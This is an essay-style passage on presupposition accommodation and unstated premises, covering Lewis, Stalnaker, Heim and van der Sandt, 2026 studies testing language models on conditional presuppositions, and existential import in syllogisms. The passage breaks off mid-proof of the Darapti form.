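# Silent accommodation of unstated presuppositions in language-model reasoning

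## What does it mean to accommodate a premise silently?

A reasoner silently accommodates a premise when it uses one that nobody has stated and does not mention having added it. The word "accommodation" comes from the study of language, where it describes how listeners quietly accept what a speaker takes for granted. Language models can do something similar when they reason in writing. Before answering, a model often writes a sequence of steps, called a reasoning chain. People read those steps to judge whether to trust the answer, so it matters whether the steps include everything the answer depends on.

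Suppose a user tells a model that a museum closes at five and that Dana left her office for the museum at four, then asks whether she got there before closing. The model writes that the museum closes at five, that Dana left at four, that four is an hour before five, and that she therefore arrived in time. The first three steps are correct, but the conclusion also requires that the trip took less than an hour, which neither the user nor the model stated. The answer may well be right, since most trips to a museum are short. But a reader who checks the reasoning line by line will find no false premise and no mention of how long the trip took.

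### Presupposition and common ground

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "his sister called" takes for granted that he has a sister. Early work was almost entirely about phrases of the form "the so-and-so", and the standard example is "The king of France is bald", said when France has no king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes the dispute over this sentence. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that it is false, because its logical form contains the claim that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that using the phrase when there is no king may produce a sentence that is neither true nor false, an idea that goes back to Gottlob Frege in 1892. Strawson's view leads to a definition on which one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

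The disagreement matters when checking an argument. If Russell is right, a step about the king of France is false, and a search for false steps will find it. If Strawson is right, the step is neither true nor false, so the search will miss it. Both agree that the sentence cannot be true unless France has a king, which is enough to identify the premise.

Negation gives a rough test for whether a sentence presupposes something. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies both that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still implies that somebody stole them, but no longer that the knave did something illegal. Linguists say that an implication that survives in this way projects, though projection is more complicated under "if". They call the word or construction responsible a trigger. Triggers are very common in ordinary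 prose and include "stop", "know", "before", possessives and proper names.

Robert Stalnaker shifted the account of presupposition from sentences to what speakers take for granted when they talk. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines this precisely. A proposition is common ground in a group when all members accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief, since people can accept things for the sake of argument or to simplify a problem. People discussing a logic puzzle about imaginary animals, for example, can share a lot of common ground that none of them believes. Stalnaker's view may differ little from Strawson's in practice. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* points out that Strawson already tied presupposition to utterances, and that Stalnaker allowed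 for sentences that are appropriate only when the speaker presupposes a particular thing.

Speakers constantly use sentences whose presuppositions are not yet common ground, and the conversation continues anyway. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained this with a rule of accommodation. If a remark is acceptable only given a presupposition that was not already in place, then, other things being equal and within certain limits, the presupposition takes effect when the remark is made, "provided that nobody objects". This is why it sounds odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children". The first half already presupposes that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing. Lewis compared the presuppositions in a conversation to the score in a game, but one that tends to adjust so that the latest move counts as correct. In baseball,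 by contrast, a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four; he has simply played incorrectly.

### Triggers, missing premises and conventions

Lewis's rule covers whatever a remark requires, so it groups together things that we need to distinguish when we study an argument.

Some presuppositions are triggered by particular wording. If the user adds that Dana's brother was waiting for her at the museum, and asks whether any of her family was there, a model that answers "yes, her brother" has accepted the premise that Dana has a brother. The possessive triggers this premise, and "Dana's brother was not waiting" would still imply it. The model would accommodate it openly by writing that the question takes Dana to have a brother and that the answer relies on that premise. It accommodates the premise silently by answering without mentioning it. Silence does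 little harm here, because the user brought up the brother and presumably knows about him. It does more harm when the trigger first appears in the model's chain of reasoning. If the model writes "her return ticket is valid until seven, so she can stay until closing", and nobody has mentioned a ticket, the reader has to accommodate one even though the model had no information about it.

The length of Dana's trip, by contrast, is a missing premise. No word in "Dana left her office for the museum at four" indicates that the trip was short, and negating the sentence or turning it into a question implies nothing about the trip's length either. The premise is needed to get from what the user said to what the model concluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises presuppositions without triggers, such as a writer's assumption that readers understand English, but those are attitudes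 of a speaker, and a missing premise need not be anybody's attitude. The user may have no view about how long the trip takes. The model would accommodate the premise openly if it answered "assuming the trip takes under an hour, yes". In the original chain, it did so silently, relying on the premise without stating it.

Finding a missing premise means asking what would make the conclusion follow, since linguistic tests do not help, and usually several premises would. Together with what is stated, either "the trip took less than an hour" or "the museum is next door to the office" would imply that Dana arrived in time. So would the conditional "if everything stated is true, Dana arrived in time", but a conditional of this kind always makes the conclusion follow without explaining anything. Identifying the premise a chain relied on therefore takes some judgment, and two careful readers could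 name different ones.

The border with triggered presupposition is not perfectly sharp either. The encyclopedia discusses Irene Heim's example "John read a book about Schubert and wrote to the author". Strictly, "the author" triggers only the presupposition that an author exists. Readers infer from general knowledge that this person wrote the book John read, and theorists disagree about whether that further inference counts as accommodation.

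Background conventions differ from both. Standard first-order logic assumes that the domain, the collection of things under discussion, contains at least one thing. That is why "everything is identical to itself" yields "something is identical to itself". This step depends on a choice of logical system made before the argument began. A writer accommodates the convention openly by naming the system or stating that the domain is non-empty. Logic exercises nearly always leave it unstated, which is harmless as long as the reader works under the same convention. Whether "all unicorns are white" commits a speaker to the existence of a unicorn is a separate dispute, since a non-empty domain may contain no unicorns.

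A reader who doubts that Dana has a brother can find the word that introduced that assumption, and one who doubts that the domain is non-empty can look up the logical system being used. But nothing in the text shows that a length was assumed for the trip.

### Why people go along, and where they stop

Between people, accommodation is normal and mostly a good thing. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob, who has never heard of her having a sister, that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Both then recognise that Alice takes it to be common ground that she has a sister. Bob also knows that Alice is in a position to know, so he comes to believe it, and it becomes common ground. Neither of them has pretended anything, and Alice didn't need a separate sentence to tell Bob that she has a sister.

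In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (2008), von Fintel describes accommodation as adjusting the context "quietly and without fuss" so that it meets a sentence's requirements. Some critics object that if speakers can presuppose things their listeners do not know, presuppositions cannot be requirements on shared information. In a draft of the same paper, von Fintel (2006) answers that the information has to be shared by the time listeners accept the sentence, which is slightly after the speaker utters it. The draft adds that listeners will cooperate when they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or when they do not care enough about the point to interrupt.

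When neither holds, accommodation should fail. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, compare two excuses for arriving late. Colleagues would accept "my car wouldn't start" without comment, even if most of them take the bus, but not "my camel wouldn't wake up." Listeners may also object when the presupposition is itself significant news. In an example from von Fintel that Stalnaker borrows, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle within days. Her father can fairly protest that he did not know she had a fiancé. Listeners are also unlikely to accommodate a presupposition that everyone present believes is false.

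Some requirements concern facts that even a cooperative listener cannot change by adopting a new belief. Saul Kripke's example, "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too", requires the conversation to have already mentioned someone else who is dining there.

These limits are only tendencies. Kissine and Pantazi cite a school's notice reading "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to the commencement exercises". The notice still informs parents of the ban, even though "regret" presupposes it, it is the main point of the notice, and parents might well want to dispute it. They also describe experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues in which people accepted false presuppositions. After watching a film of a car accident, participants answered questions about objects that had never appeared in it. Those asked with "the" ("Did you see the ...?") reported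 seeing the objects 15% of the time, against 7% for those asked with "a". In a later study, participants saw slides of a car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then answered a question that presupposed one of the two signs. When the question matched the slide, 75% later picked out the slide they had seen, compared with 41% when it did not match, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

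On one view, a presupposition that is new to the listener is just another assertion, equally open to challenge. If so, an implausible claim should be no harder to accept when it is presupposed than when it is asserted. Singh, Fedorenko and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction in *Accommodating presuppositions is inappropriate in implausible contexts*, analysing data from 105 participants. Each participant read pairs of sentences a few words at a time, pressing one key to continue and another as soon as the text stopped making sense. In one experiment, Bill went to a club in some versions and to the circus in others, and then "a bouncer" or "the bouncer" argued with him there. The reader learns from either phrase that there was a bouncer, but only "the bouncer" presupposes it.

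The second experiment tested "too". The sentences varied in whether John would go to the pool or to the mall, and in whether Peter would go swimming "tomorrow" or "too". The figures below give the share of trials in which participants were still reading at the end.

| Setting | "a bouncer" | "the bouncer" | "tomorrow" | "too" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 97% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Implausible | 50% | 46% | 79% | 40% |

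In implausible settings, both triggers did reliably worse than their controls, which supports the view that accommodation is a separate process. "Too" looks far more damaging than "the", and only "too" reliably affected reading times. However, its control is weaker. "Peter will go swimming tomorrow" does not convey that John swims at the mall, so part of the 39-point gap comes from the strange content rather than from presupposing it. The bouncer sentences keep the content the same, and there presupposing it lowers the score by four points. Changing the setting from the club to the circus lowered the score by 47 points even with "a".

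In the plausible rows, the choice of words made almost no difference. However, *Presupposition processing declines with age* reviews other studies in which readers took longer over "the" phrases that had no supporting context. Singh and colleagues suggest that such delays may come from introducing any new character, which "a bouncer" also does. Based on their evidence, readers accept a plausible presupposition about as readily as a plausible assertion.

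### From conversation to reasoning chains

The participants in these experiments weren't reading a language model's reasoning, so we can only infer what the results imply for it. The inference is worrying because the unstated premises in a model's chain of reasoning are likely to be plausible, like Dana's short trip, and people tend to accept plausible content without questioning it. Lewis's rule lets people object to a presupposition, but this safeguard only works if someone notices the presupposition.

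The other safeguard, the speaker's authority, is often absent. Bob accepts that Alice has a sister because Alice knows whether she has one. A model that fills in the length of Dana's trip has less information about it than the user does, or at best the same amount.

The larger difference is in the text's purpose. Alice's remark explains an absence, and it still does so if Bob has a slightly wrong picture of her family. People read a reasoning chain as a justification, much as they read a proof, and proofs follow the baseball rule: a step that needs a premise does not thereby supply it. A reader can test a stated premise against the question or the world, but must first reconstruct an unstated one, which means redoing part of the reasoning that the chain was there to show.

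Stating every premise is not a sensible remedy. The encyclopedia entry opens by listing what one of its own sentences presupposes, including that it had more than one author and would have at least two readers, and ends the list with "And so on". A workable standard has to be narrower, perhaps stating only the premises that the answer depends on and that could easily be false. Dana's trip qualifies. The premise that the museum's five o'clock and Dana's four o'clock fall on the same day probably does not, though a strict reader could disagree.

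A model that leaves a gap in its reasoning may not have used a premise at all. It may have assumed that the trip was short, or it may have made a bad inference without any such assumption, and the two chains would look identical. One way to test this is to add that the trip takes ninety minutes and run the model again. If it no longer concludes that "she arrived in time", it had probably filled in a short trip by default. If it still reaches that conclusion, the inference is better described as a plain mistake. Either way, the reader of the original chain was given an answer that depended on something not written there. We still need to find out when models leave such premises unstated and what kind of test would reveal it.

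## How do presuppositions behave inside "if" sentences, and do models follow?

In their reasoning chains, models often try one case and then another, or assume something in order to refute it. The steps they write under each supposition contain triggers such as "her" and "the". What a trigger presupposes may hold only under that supposition or throughout the argument, and a model that confuses the two can reach a wrong answer. Linguists have studied a version of this problem in "if" sentences since about 1970, and two studies from 2026 tested language models on it.

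### What gets out of an embedded clause

Negation is one of several tests for projection. "If it's the knave that stole the tarts, he will be punished" still implies that somebody stole the tarts, and so does the clause about the knave when it is put in a question or after "maybe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several tests, because a single one can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which looks like a presupposition, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't suggest that.

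Karttunen (1973), in *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, showed that presuppositions don't always survive when a sentence is embedded in a larger one, and sorted the expressions that embed sentences into holes, plugs and filters. Holes, such as "know", "stop" and "possible", let every presupposition through. Plugs, mostly verbs of saying, block them all, so "Cecilia asked Fred to kiss her again" can be true even if Fred has never kissed her. But plugs may block less than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition*, people who hear that Mary told Jim the king of France was bald will assume that France has a king, unless they already know otherwise.

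The words "if", "and" and "or" are called filters because they let some presuppositions through and stop others. Under Karttunen's rule, "if A, then B" presupposes everything that A presupposes, plus everything that B presupposes and A doesn't entail. So "If baldness is hereditary, then all of Jack's children are bald" presupposes that Jack has children, but "If Jack has children, then all of Jack's children are bald" doesn't, because the "if" clause entails it.

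Karttunen then found that he had to loosen his filtering rules. He imagined a speaker, Fred, who sees Geraldine in ordinary underwear and says that she either isn't a Mormon or has stopped wearing her holy underwear. Fred can say this without presupposing that Geraldine ever wore it, because he believes that all Mormons do. Being a Mormon doesn't entail wearing anything in particular, so the filtering depends on Fred's background belief. Karttunen's revised rule therefore lets "assumed facts" help with the filtering. This complicates auditing an argument, because a sentence may avoid one unstated premise only by relying on another.

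### Heim's rule and the proviso problem

In 1983, Irene Heim rebuilt Karttunen's approach as a theory of how sentences change the context of a conversation, which she treats as the set of possible worlds compatible with what the parties have accepted so far. An ordinary sentence removes the worlds in which it is false. A sentence that presupposes p can do this only if p is true in every world still in the set.

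A listener processes "if A, then B" by temporarily narrowing the context to the worlds where A is true and evaluating B there. If B presupposes p, then p must be true in all of those worlds, so the original context must already establish "if A, then p". The whole sentence presupposes only that conditional, and p may be false in worlds where A is false. Simons explains in *On Heim's approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions* that Heim hoped to derive such procedures from the truth conditions of the connecting words alone. Scott Soames later pointed out that other procedures give the same truth conditions but different presuppositions, so the order of steps is an extra assumption.

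Under Heim's rule, a listener who hears "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" excludes only the worlds where Jack dives but doesn't own a wetsuit. Worlds where he doesn't dive remain possible, whether or not he owns one. That sounds right, because a person could say this sentence without knowing whether Jack owns a wetsuit.

But for "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", the same rule yields the presupposition that John has a sister if he flies to London. Listeners instead conclude that he has a sister whether or not he flies there. Geurts (1996), in *Local Satisfaction Guaranteed*, named this the proviso problem, because the theory adds a proviso that listeners don't perceive. He called theories like Heim's "satisfaction theories" because they require the context around a trigger to satisfy its presupposition.

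Defenders of satisfaction theory usually add that, although the sentence presupposes only the conditional, listeners strengthen that presupposition when it would be strange to take for granted. The encyclopedia's example is "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wet suit". Theo's generosity has no bearing on whether he owns a wet suit, so listeners conclude that the speaker assumes he owns one whatever his mood.

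Geurts doubts that any version of this second step will work. If we add to the diving sentence's "if" clause that Theo wants to impress his girlfriend, the natural presupposition is still that he has a wet suit if he dives. The rule gives a weaker one, that he has a wet suit if he dives and wants to impress her. Plausibility doesn't always determine whether listeners strengthen a presupposition either. By the rule, "If the problem was easy, then Morton isn't the one who solved it" presupposes only that someone solved the problem if it was easy. That is a sensible assumption that needs no strengthening, yet listeners still conclude that someone solved the problem.

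### Global and local accommodation

Rob van der Sandt proposed a theory that does without the conditional presupposition and treats a presupposition much like a pronoun. It links to something already mentioned if it can, and otherwise the listener accommodates it by adding what is missing. Under Lewis's rule, the missing premise comes into force, but the rule doesn't specify where. The listener can add it to the conversation as a whole, which is called global accommodation, or only to the embedded part of the sentence, which is called local accommodation.

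Heim had already drawn this distinction, and Simons explains it with "The king of France does not have a son". Under global accommodation, the sentence means that France has a king and he has no son. Under local accommodation, it means that there is no king of France with a son, so it is true if France has no king.

Heim and van der Sandt both took global accommodation to be the default, which directly accounts for the example about John's sister. The wetsuit example needs local accommodation, which gives "if Jack is a scuba diver, he has a wetsuit and will bring it", so van der Sandt's theory must explain why the default doesn't apply. According to Singh (2015), *Presupposition projection*, theories like Heim's have trouble explaining why presuppositions so often reach the top level, while theories like van der Sandt's have trouble with those that reach it in modified form.

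Studies of how quickly people process each reading give the default some experimental support, though according to the encyclopedia nobody really knows why it should hold. Clapp argues in *Acomodo de presuposiciones vs contextualización de presuposiciones* that the default is false. All sides accept that the sister sentence and the wetsuit sentence have the same grammatical form, and that people read them differently because of what they know about sisters and wetsuits. For checking an argument, this matters more than the dispute over the default.

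### Premises that leak out of a supposition

A proof by cases requires tracking where each premise holds. The reasoner supposes the first possibility, draws a conclusion, then drops that supposition and turns to the second. A premise accommodated locally is dropped with the supposition, but one accommodated globally stays, so the reasoner can use it in a case where nothing supports it.

In an invented example, a user tells a model that Dana is visiting the museum either as a member or as a member's guest, that if she is a member she will show her card at the desk, and that anyone with a card gets into the special exhibition free. The user asks whether Dana is certain to get in free. The model supposes that Dana is a member and writes that she will show her card and get in free. It then supposes that she is a guest, writes that her card gets her in free too, and concludes that she gets in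 free either way.

The information given doesn't settle the question, since nobody said that guests have cards. The user mentioned "her card" on the supposition that Dana is a member, and the model wrongly carried it into the case where she isn't. Each step seems to apply something the user said. If the user had said instead that Dana's sister would sign her in if she is a member, the model could reasonably have assumed that Dana has a sister in both cases. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a model can't rely on grammar to treat the card and the sister differently.

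The same mistake does more damage in a proof by contradiction. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, we can suppose that there is a largest one, multiply together all the primes up to it, and add one. None of those primes divides the result, so it must have a prime factor larger than the largest prime, which is impossible. The phrase "the largest prime" is fine within the proof because the supposition supplies what it presupposes. But someone who accommodates that presupposition globally will still assume that a largest prime exists after proving that there isn't one. Their assumptions then contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

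The 2026 studies examine only how models read single sentences, so they don't show whether models make this mistake in long chains of reasoning.

### How people and models rate the wetsuit

In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 "if" sentences in which a possessive triggers the presupposition. They paired each of 30 possessions, from smartphones to boats, with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant "if" clause. For the wetsuit, the three conditions are that Jack is a scuba diver, that Tim likes swimming and that Sara likes coffee. Thirty people had already rated how likely a person was to have each item given such details, and the average rating rose from 2.8 for irrelevant details to 5.5 for relevant ones.

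In the main study, 120 people and four models read the 90 sentences and rated each presupposition, such as that Jack has a wetsuit, from 0 (very unlikely to be true) to 7 (very likely). They were told to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. Half the people also saw a line of background, such as that Jack is from Ottawa, and the models did the task with and without it. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all since superseded.

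The table gives ratings without the background line. The figures for people are sums of the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model, and the figures for the language models are averages over all items.

| Rater | Relevant "if" | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, common possessions | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| People, middling | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| People, rare possessions | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
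| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, especially for rare possessions. Azin and colleagues suggest that people relied on how common the possession is when the two halves of the sentence had no useful link. GPT-5 and Gemini did the opposite. They were more confident that Sara-type characters had the possession than that Jack-type characters did, with or without the background line.

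Satisfaction theory can predict this, so it is not necessarily an error. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that Jack dives and an even chance that Sara likes coffee. Nine in ten divers own a wetsuit, and so do one in twenty other people, whether or not they like coffee. Heim's rule excludes only the worlds where the "if" clause is true and there is no wetsuit. That leaves Jack with a 50% chance of owning one and Sara with about 10%, so Jack's chance is higher, as it is in the human ratings.

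The strengthening step reverses the order of the two figures. "If Sara likes coffee, she has a wetsuit" is a bizarre thing to take for granted, so the listener concludes that she has one whether or not she likes coffee. Her figure rises to 100% while Jack's stays at 50%. Azin and colleagues describe much the same reasoning when they explain their design. According to the theories they draw on, when the "if" clause makes the presupposition much more likely, listeners take it to hold only under that condition. Otherwise, they take it to hold generally. The participants' ratings went against that prediction, while the two larger models' ratings matched the prediction.

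The agreement is only in direction. If GPT-5 and Gemini had adopted the conditional reading, their ratings of the relevant sentences should have been near the middle of the scale, but they were 5.8 and 6.6. That looks more like van der Sandt's default. Both models seem to accept the presupposition globally almost everywhere, though slightly less strongly when the "if" clause could explain it.

The question participants were asked also complicates the comparison. Their ratings of how likely Jack is to own a wetsuit depend both on what they think the speaker takes for granted and on what they already believe about wetsuits. Mentioning scuba diving may also suggest that Jack dives, which would raise his rating under any theory. Asking about the conditional as well would help. Under satisfaction theory, raters should accept "if Jack is a scuba diver, he has a wetsuit" while remaining unsure whether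 he has one, but they should accept both claims about Sara.

GPT-5 gave the same rating, 6, to the scuba diver's wetsuit and the coffee drinker's. Its explanation relied on the word "his" and on general knowledge about ownership, and didn't address whether diving makes a wetsuit more likely. Azin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the wording. They may be right, but global accommodation in both sentences would also produce equal ratings. The omission in the explanation is better evidence, because a model that doesn't make that comparison can't distinguish the card from the sister in Dana's case.

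### Ratings and stated reasoning come apart

No model's ranking of the 90 sentences closely matched the human ranking. Qwen came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.25 without the background line and 0.38 with it, where 1 would mean an identical order. Llama's correlations were 0.21 and 0.30. Gemini's correlation was significant only with the background line (0.26), and GPT-5's was not significant with or without it. Azin and colleagues call Qwen's ranking very close to the human one, which overstates a correlation of 0.38. Llama's ratings differed least from the human ratings, by 1.14 points on average, followed by Qwen's and GPT-5's at about 1.3 and Gemini's at 1.90.

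The models also had to write out their reasoning before giving a rating. A judge model, Claude Haiku, marked each explanation against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 52 without the background line and 59 with it. The checklist covered, for example, whether the model had identified the trigger, considered how relevant the "if" clause was, and given a rating that fitted its reasoning. With the background line, the models met these shares of the criteria.

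| Model | All criteria | Reading the trigger and the "if" correctly | Handling the presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 61% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 17% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 23% | 42% |

The models whose ratings were most like people's gave the worst explanations. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models may be matching surface patterns. They also allow that the larger models may just be better at putting things into words, and that a written explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They acknowledge, too, that they based the checklist on satisfaction theory and that people may not reason that way. If people don't, a model that reasons according to the theory could score well on the checklist and differ from people in its ratings for the same reason.

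The marking was fairly reliable but far from perfect. Two doctoral students in linguistics checked 5% of the explanations and agreed with each other on 89% of the judgments, and with the judge model on 79%. The effect of the background line is less clear. According to the paper's text, it generally improves the checklist scores, but in the paper's table every model's total falls by 7 to 12 points. The category scores average out to roughly the printed totals, which suggests the table is right. Part of the fall comes from an extra category for using the background, on which every model did badly.

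The study's main limitation for understanding silent accommodation is that every prompt stated the presupposition and asked about it, so the results don't show whether a model would have mentioned Jack's wetsuit on its own. They do suggest that a small model can accept a presupposition with some confidence while explaining poorly where it came from.

### The proviso problem as an inference task

Earlier work suggested that presupposition triggers lead models to accept conclusions that don't follow. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) put sentences under triggers such as "they are aware that" and asked models what followed. The triggers made the OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, more likely to say that a conclusion followed, whether or not it did. Those models are now outdated, but a study designed around the proviso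 problem found a similar weakness.

In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences, such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" and "Theo has a wife", and asked whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They produced about 8,500 pairs by varying 900 from *Let's CONFER*, a dataset the same four researchers published in 2025.

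Each pair has two labels. The human label is usually that the conclusion follows. The theory label is always that the conclusion remains open, because Heim's rule, applied without strengthening, gives only "if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife". The researchers say they chose this contrast to probe models, not to judge the theories. The human labels follow the original dataset rather than a new survey, and a single linguist checked the new variations.

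RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models trained for this kind of inference task, matched the human label on all 900 original pairs and the theory label on none. But the human label is "it follows" for every pair, so a model that always gave that answer would score just as well. Llama 3.2 1B matched the human label on 74% to 86% of the pairs, depending on the type of sentence, and Gemma 3 1B did worse.

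One test changed the trigger phrase so that the conclusion no longer followed. For example, it paired a sentence saying that if Nadia attends a conference, she'll never watch *Titanic* again with the conclusion that she has watched *Star Wars*. Before further training, the models correctly classified such conclusions as undetermined in only 24% to 52% of cases. After training on the CONFER data, all four fell below 4% on the sentences with "again". Results for possessives varied widely, with Llama above 80% on one group of sentences and DeBERTa at zero.

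Azin and colleagues conclude that the models' answers depended on the trigger phrase's position and very little on its meaning. Training partly caused this. When the researchers changed only irrelevant context around "again" and left the presupposition intact, three of the trained models got fewer than 15% of the sentences right and Llama got 47%. Before training, every model except Gemma had scored above 80% on the same sentences. The researchers attribute the trained models' errors to an accidental pattern in the training data, where examples with "again" after a related "if" clause were often labeled "remains open".

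These models are very small, and a current reasoning model might not confuse *Titanic* with *Star Wars*. The distinction between the sister and wetsuit cases is harder, and the study helps little with it because its human label for both is "it follows." *Let's CONFER* concedes that good test items are hard to write because there is no comprehensive theory.

A proof by cases would avoid much of that difficulty, because the problem can determine the right answer. An experimenter could give a model two versions of Dana's problem. In one, the user says outright that Dana has a card whether she is a member or a guest. In the other, the user says only that she will show her card if she is a member. If the model gives the same confident answer to both, without mentioning that guests would need cards too, it has carried the assumption that Dana has a card from the member case into the guest case.

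## Does "all" commit a model to "some"?

If all unicorns are hairy animals, does it follow that some unicorns are hairy animals? The conclusion implies that at least one unicorn exists, and logicians disagree about whether the premise does. If "all S are P" implies that at least one S exists, logicians say it has existential import. Several premises could have filled the gap in Dana's case, including the length of her trip, but here we can identify the missing premise exactly. Syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments built from such sentences, come in a fixed number of forms, and logicians can work out which existence premise each form needs. A study from January 2026 used those forms to test more than 30 language models.

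### Three readings of "all"

Modern textbooks follow the nineteenth-century logician George Boole and write "all S are P" as

∀x(Sx → Px)

which means that for every x, if x is an S, then x is a P. "Some S are P" becomes ∃x(Sx ∧ Px), meaning that at least one x is both. If there are no unicorns, nothing can be a counterexample to "all unicorns are hairy animals", so the sentence is true. But "some unicorns are hairy animals" is false, so the inference fails. This reading has an odd side effect, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* points out: "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" both come out true.

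The Aristotelian reading adds a second clause:

∀x(Sx → Px) ∧ ∃xSx

If "all" implies existence, "all unicorns are hairy animals" is false when there are no unicorns, and the inference to "some" is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition*, most English speakers tend to understand "every" this way. Textbook authors usually defend the other reading by saying that their notation isn't meant to capture every nuance of ordinary language, and that scientists often generalise about things that may not exist. A universal claim can even be meant to ensure that nothing fits its description, as with a claim about deserters in *Module 3*, a chapter of a Pima Open logic textbook.

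Pereira-Fariña (2014), in *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements*, argues that people only sometimes assume that the subject of an "all" statement exists, so the assumption can't be part of what "all" means. He recommends stating it as a separate premise whenever an argument needs it. For example, to get from "all Martians are blond" to "some Martians are blond", a writer would add that there is at least one Martian.

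The name "Aristotelian" simplifies the history. For Aristotle, "no S is P" didn't imply that there were any S. He also wrote "not every S is P" where later writers put "some S is not P", and his version is true if there are no S. People who write tests for language models usually assume that every term has members. The same syllogisms are valid on both approaches.

In 1952, Strawson proposed another reading, on which "all unicorns are hairy animals" is neither true nor false if there are no unicorns. He had already used this idea for the king of France. He also redefined entailment so that one sentence entails another if there is no case in which the first is true and the second false. The inference from "all" to "some" then holds, because "all unicorns are hairy animals" has a truth value only if there are unicorns, and if all of them are hairy, some are.

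Linguists now use a version of this called Strawson entailment, which von Fintel named in *NPI Licensing, Strawson Entailment, and Context Dependency* (1999). Premises Strawson-entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are true and the presuppositions of both are satisfied. *A note on (Strawson) entailment* (Sharvit 2017) builds on the idea because classical entailment doesn't allow for sentences that may lack a truth value.

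What a model does when it infers "some" from "all" depends on the reading of "all". On Aristotle's reading, it adds nothing, because the premise already asserts that unicorns exist. On Strawson's, it accommodates a presupposition triggered by the word "all", much as a listener accepts that John has a sister. On Boole's, it adds a premise that no word in the input supplies.

Strawson's standard is risky for long chains of reasoning, as Timothy Smiley pointed out in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example:

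1. No man is a chimera.
2. No chimera is a man.
3. Every chimera is a non-man.
4. Some chimera is a non-man.
5. Some non-man is a chimera.

Line 1 is true and line 5 is false, since there are non-men but no chimeras. Yet Strawson's definition permits every step. Lines 2 to 4 have no truth value because they are about chimeras, so no single step goes from a true sentence to a false one. Anyone who used this standard to check a model's reasoning one step at a time would approve the whole chain. To catch the error, they would have to write "there are chimeras" beside line 2 and treat it as a premise from then on.

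### The nine forms that need an existence premise

A syllogism has three terms: the subject of the conclusion (S), the predicate of the conclusion (P), and the middle term (M), which appears in both premises. Each of the three sentences can begin with "all", "no" or "some", or take the form "some ... are not", and the terms in the premises can be arranged in four ways. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms, of which 24 are valid if every term has members, but only 15 are valid on Boole's reading.

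The other nine forms draw a "some" conclusion from two premises that begin with "all" or "no". If nothing falls under any of the three terms, both premises are true on Boole's reading and the conclusion is false. The 15 valid forms avoid this problem because five have conclusions that begin with "all" or "no", and the other ten have a "some" premise, which introduces an individual that the rest of the argument can refer to.

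A different existence premise is missing in different forms. The names below are the traditional ones.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbari | All M are P; all S are M | Some S are P | There is an S |
| Celaront | No M are P; all S are M | Some S are not P | There is an S |
| Cesaro | No P are M; all S are M | Some S are not P | There is an S |
| Camestrop | All P are M; no S are M | Some S are not P | There is an S |
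| Calemop | All P are M; no M are S | Some S are not P | There is an S |
| Darapti | All M are P; all M are S | Some S are P | There is an M |
| Felapton | No M are P; all M are S | Some S are not P | There is an M |
| Fesapo | No P are M; all M are S | Some S are not P | There is an M |
| Bamalip | All P are M; all M are S | Some S are P | There is a P |

The five forms that need an S to exist are weakened versions of stronger arguments. The premises of Barbari, for example, already prove that all S are P. Aristotle didn't discuss these forms, and logicians after him mostly ignored them. But they did accept Darapti, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as evidence that they took "all" to have existential import.

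Here is Darapti with unicorns as the middle term: all unicorns are hairy animals, and all unicorns have magic powers, so some things with magic powers are hairy animals. In the repaired proof below, U stands for unicorns, H for hairy animals and G for things with magic powers.

1. ∀x(Ux → Hx) (premise)
2. ∀x(Ux → Gx) (premise)
3. ∃xUx (the added premise)
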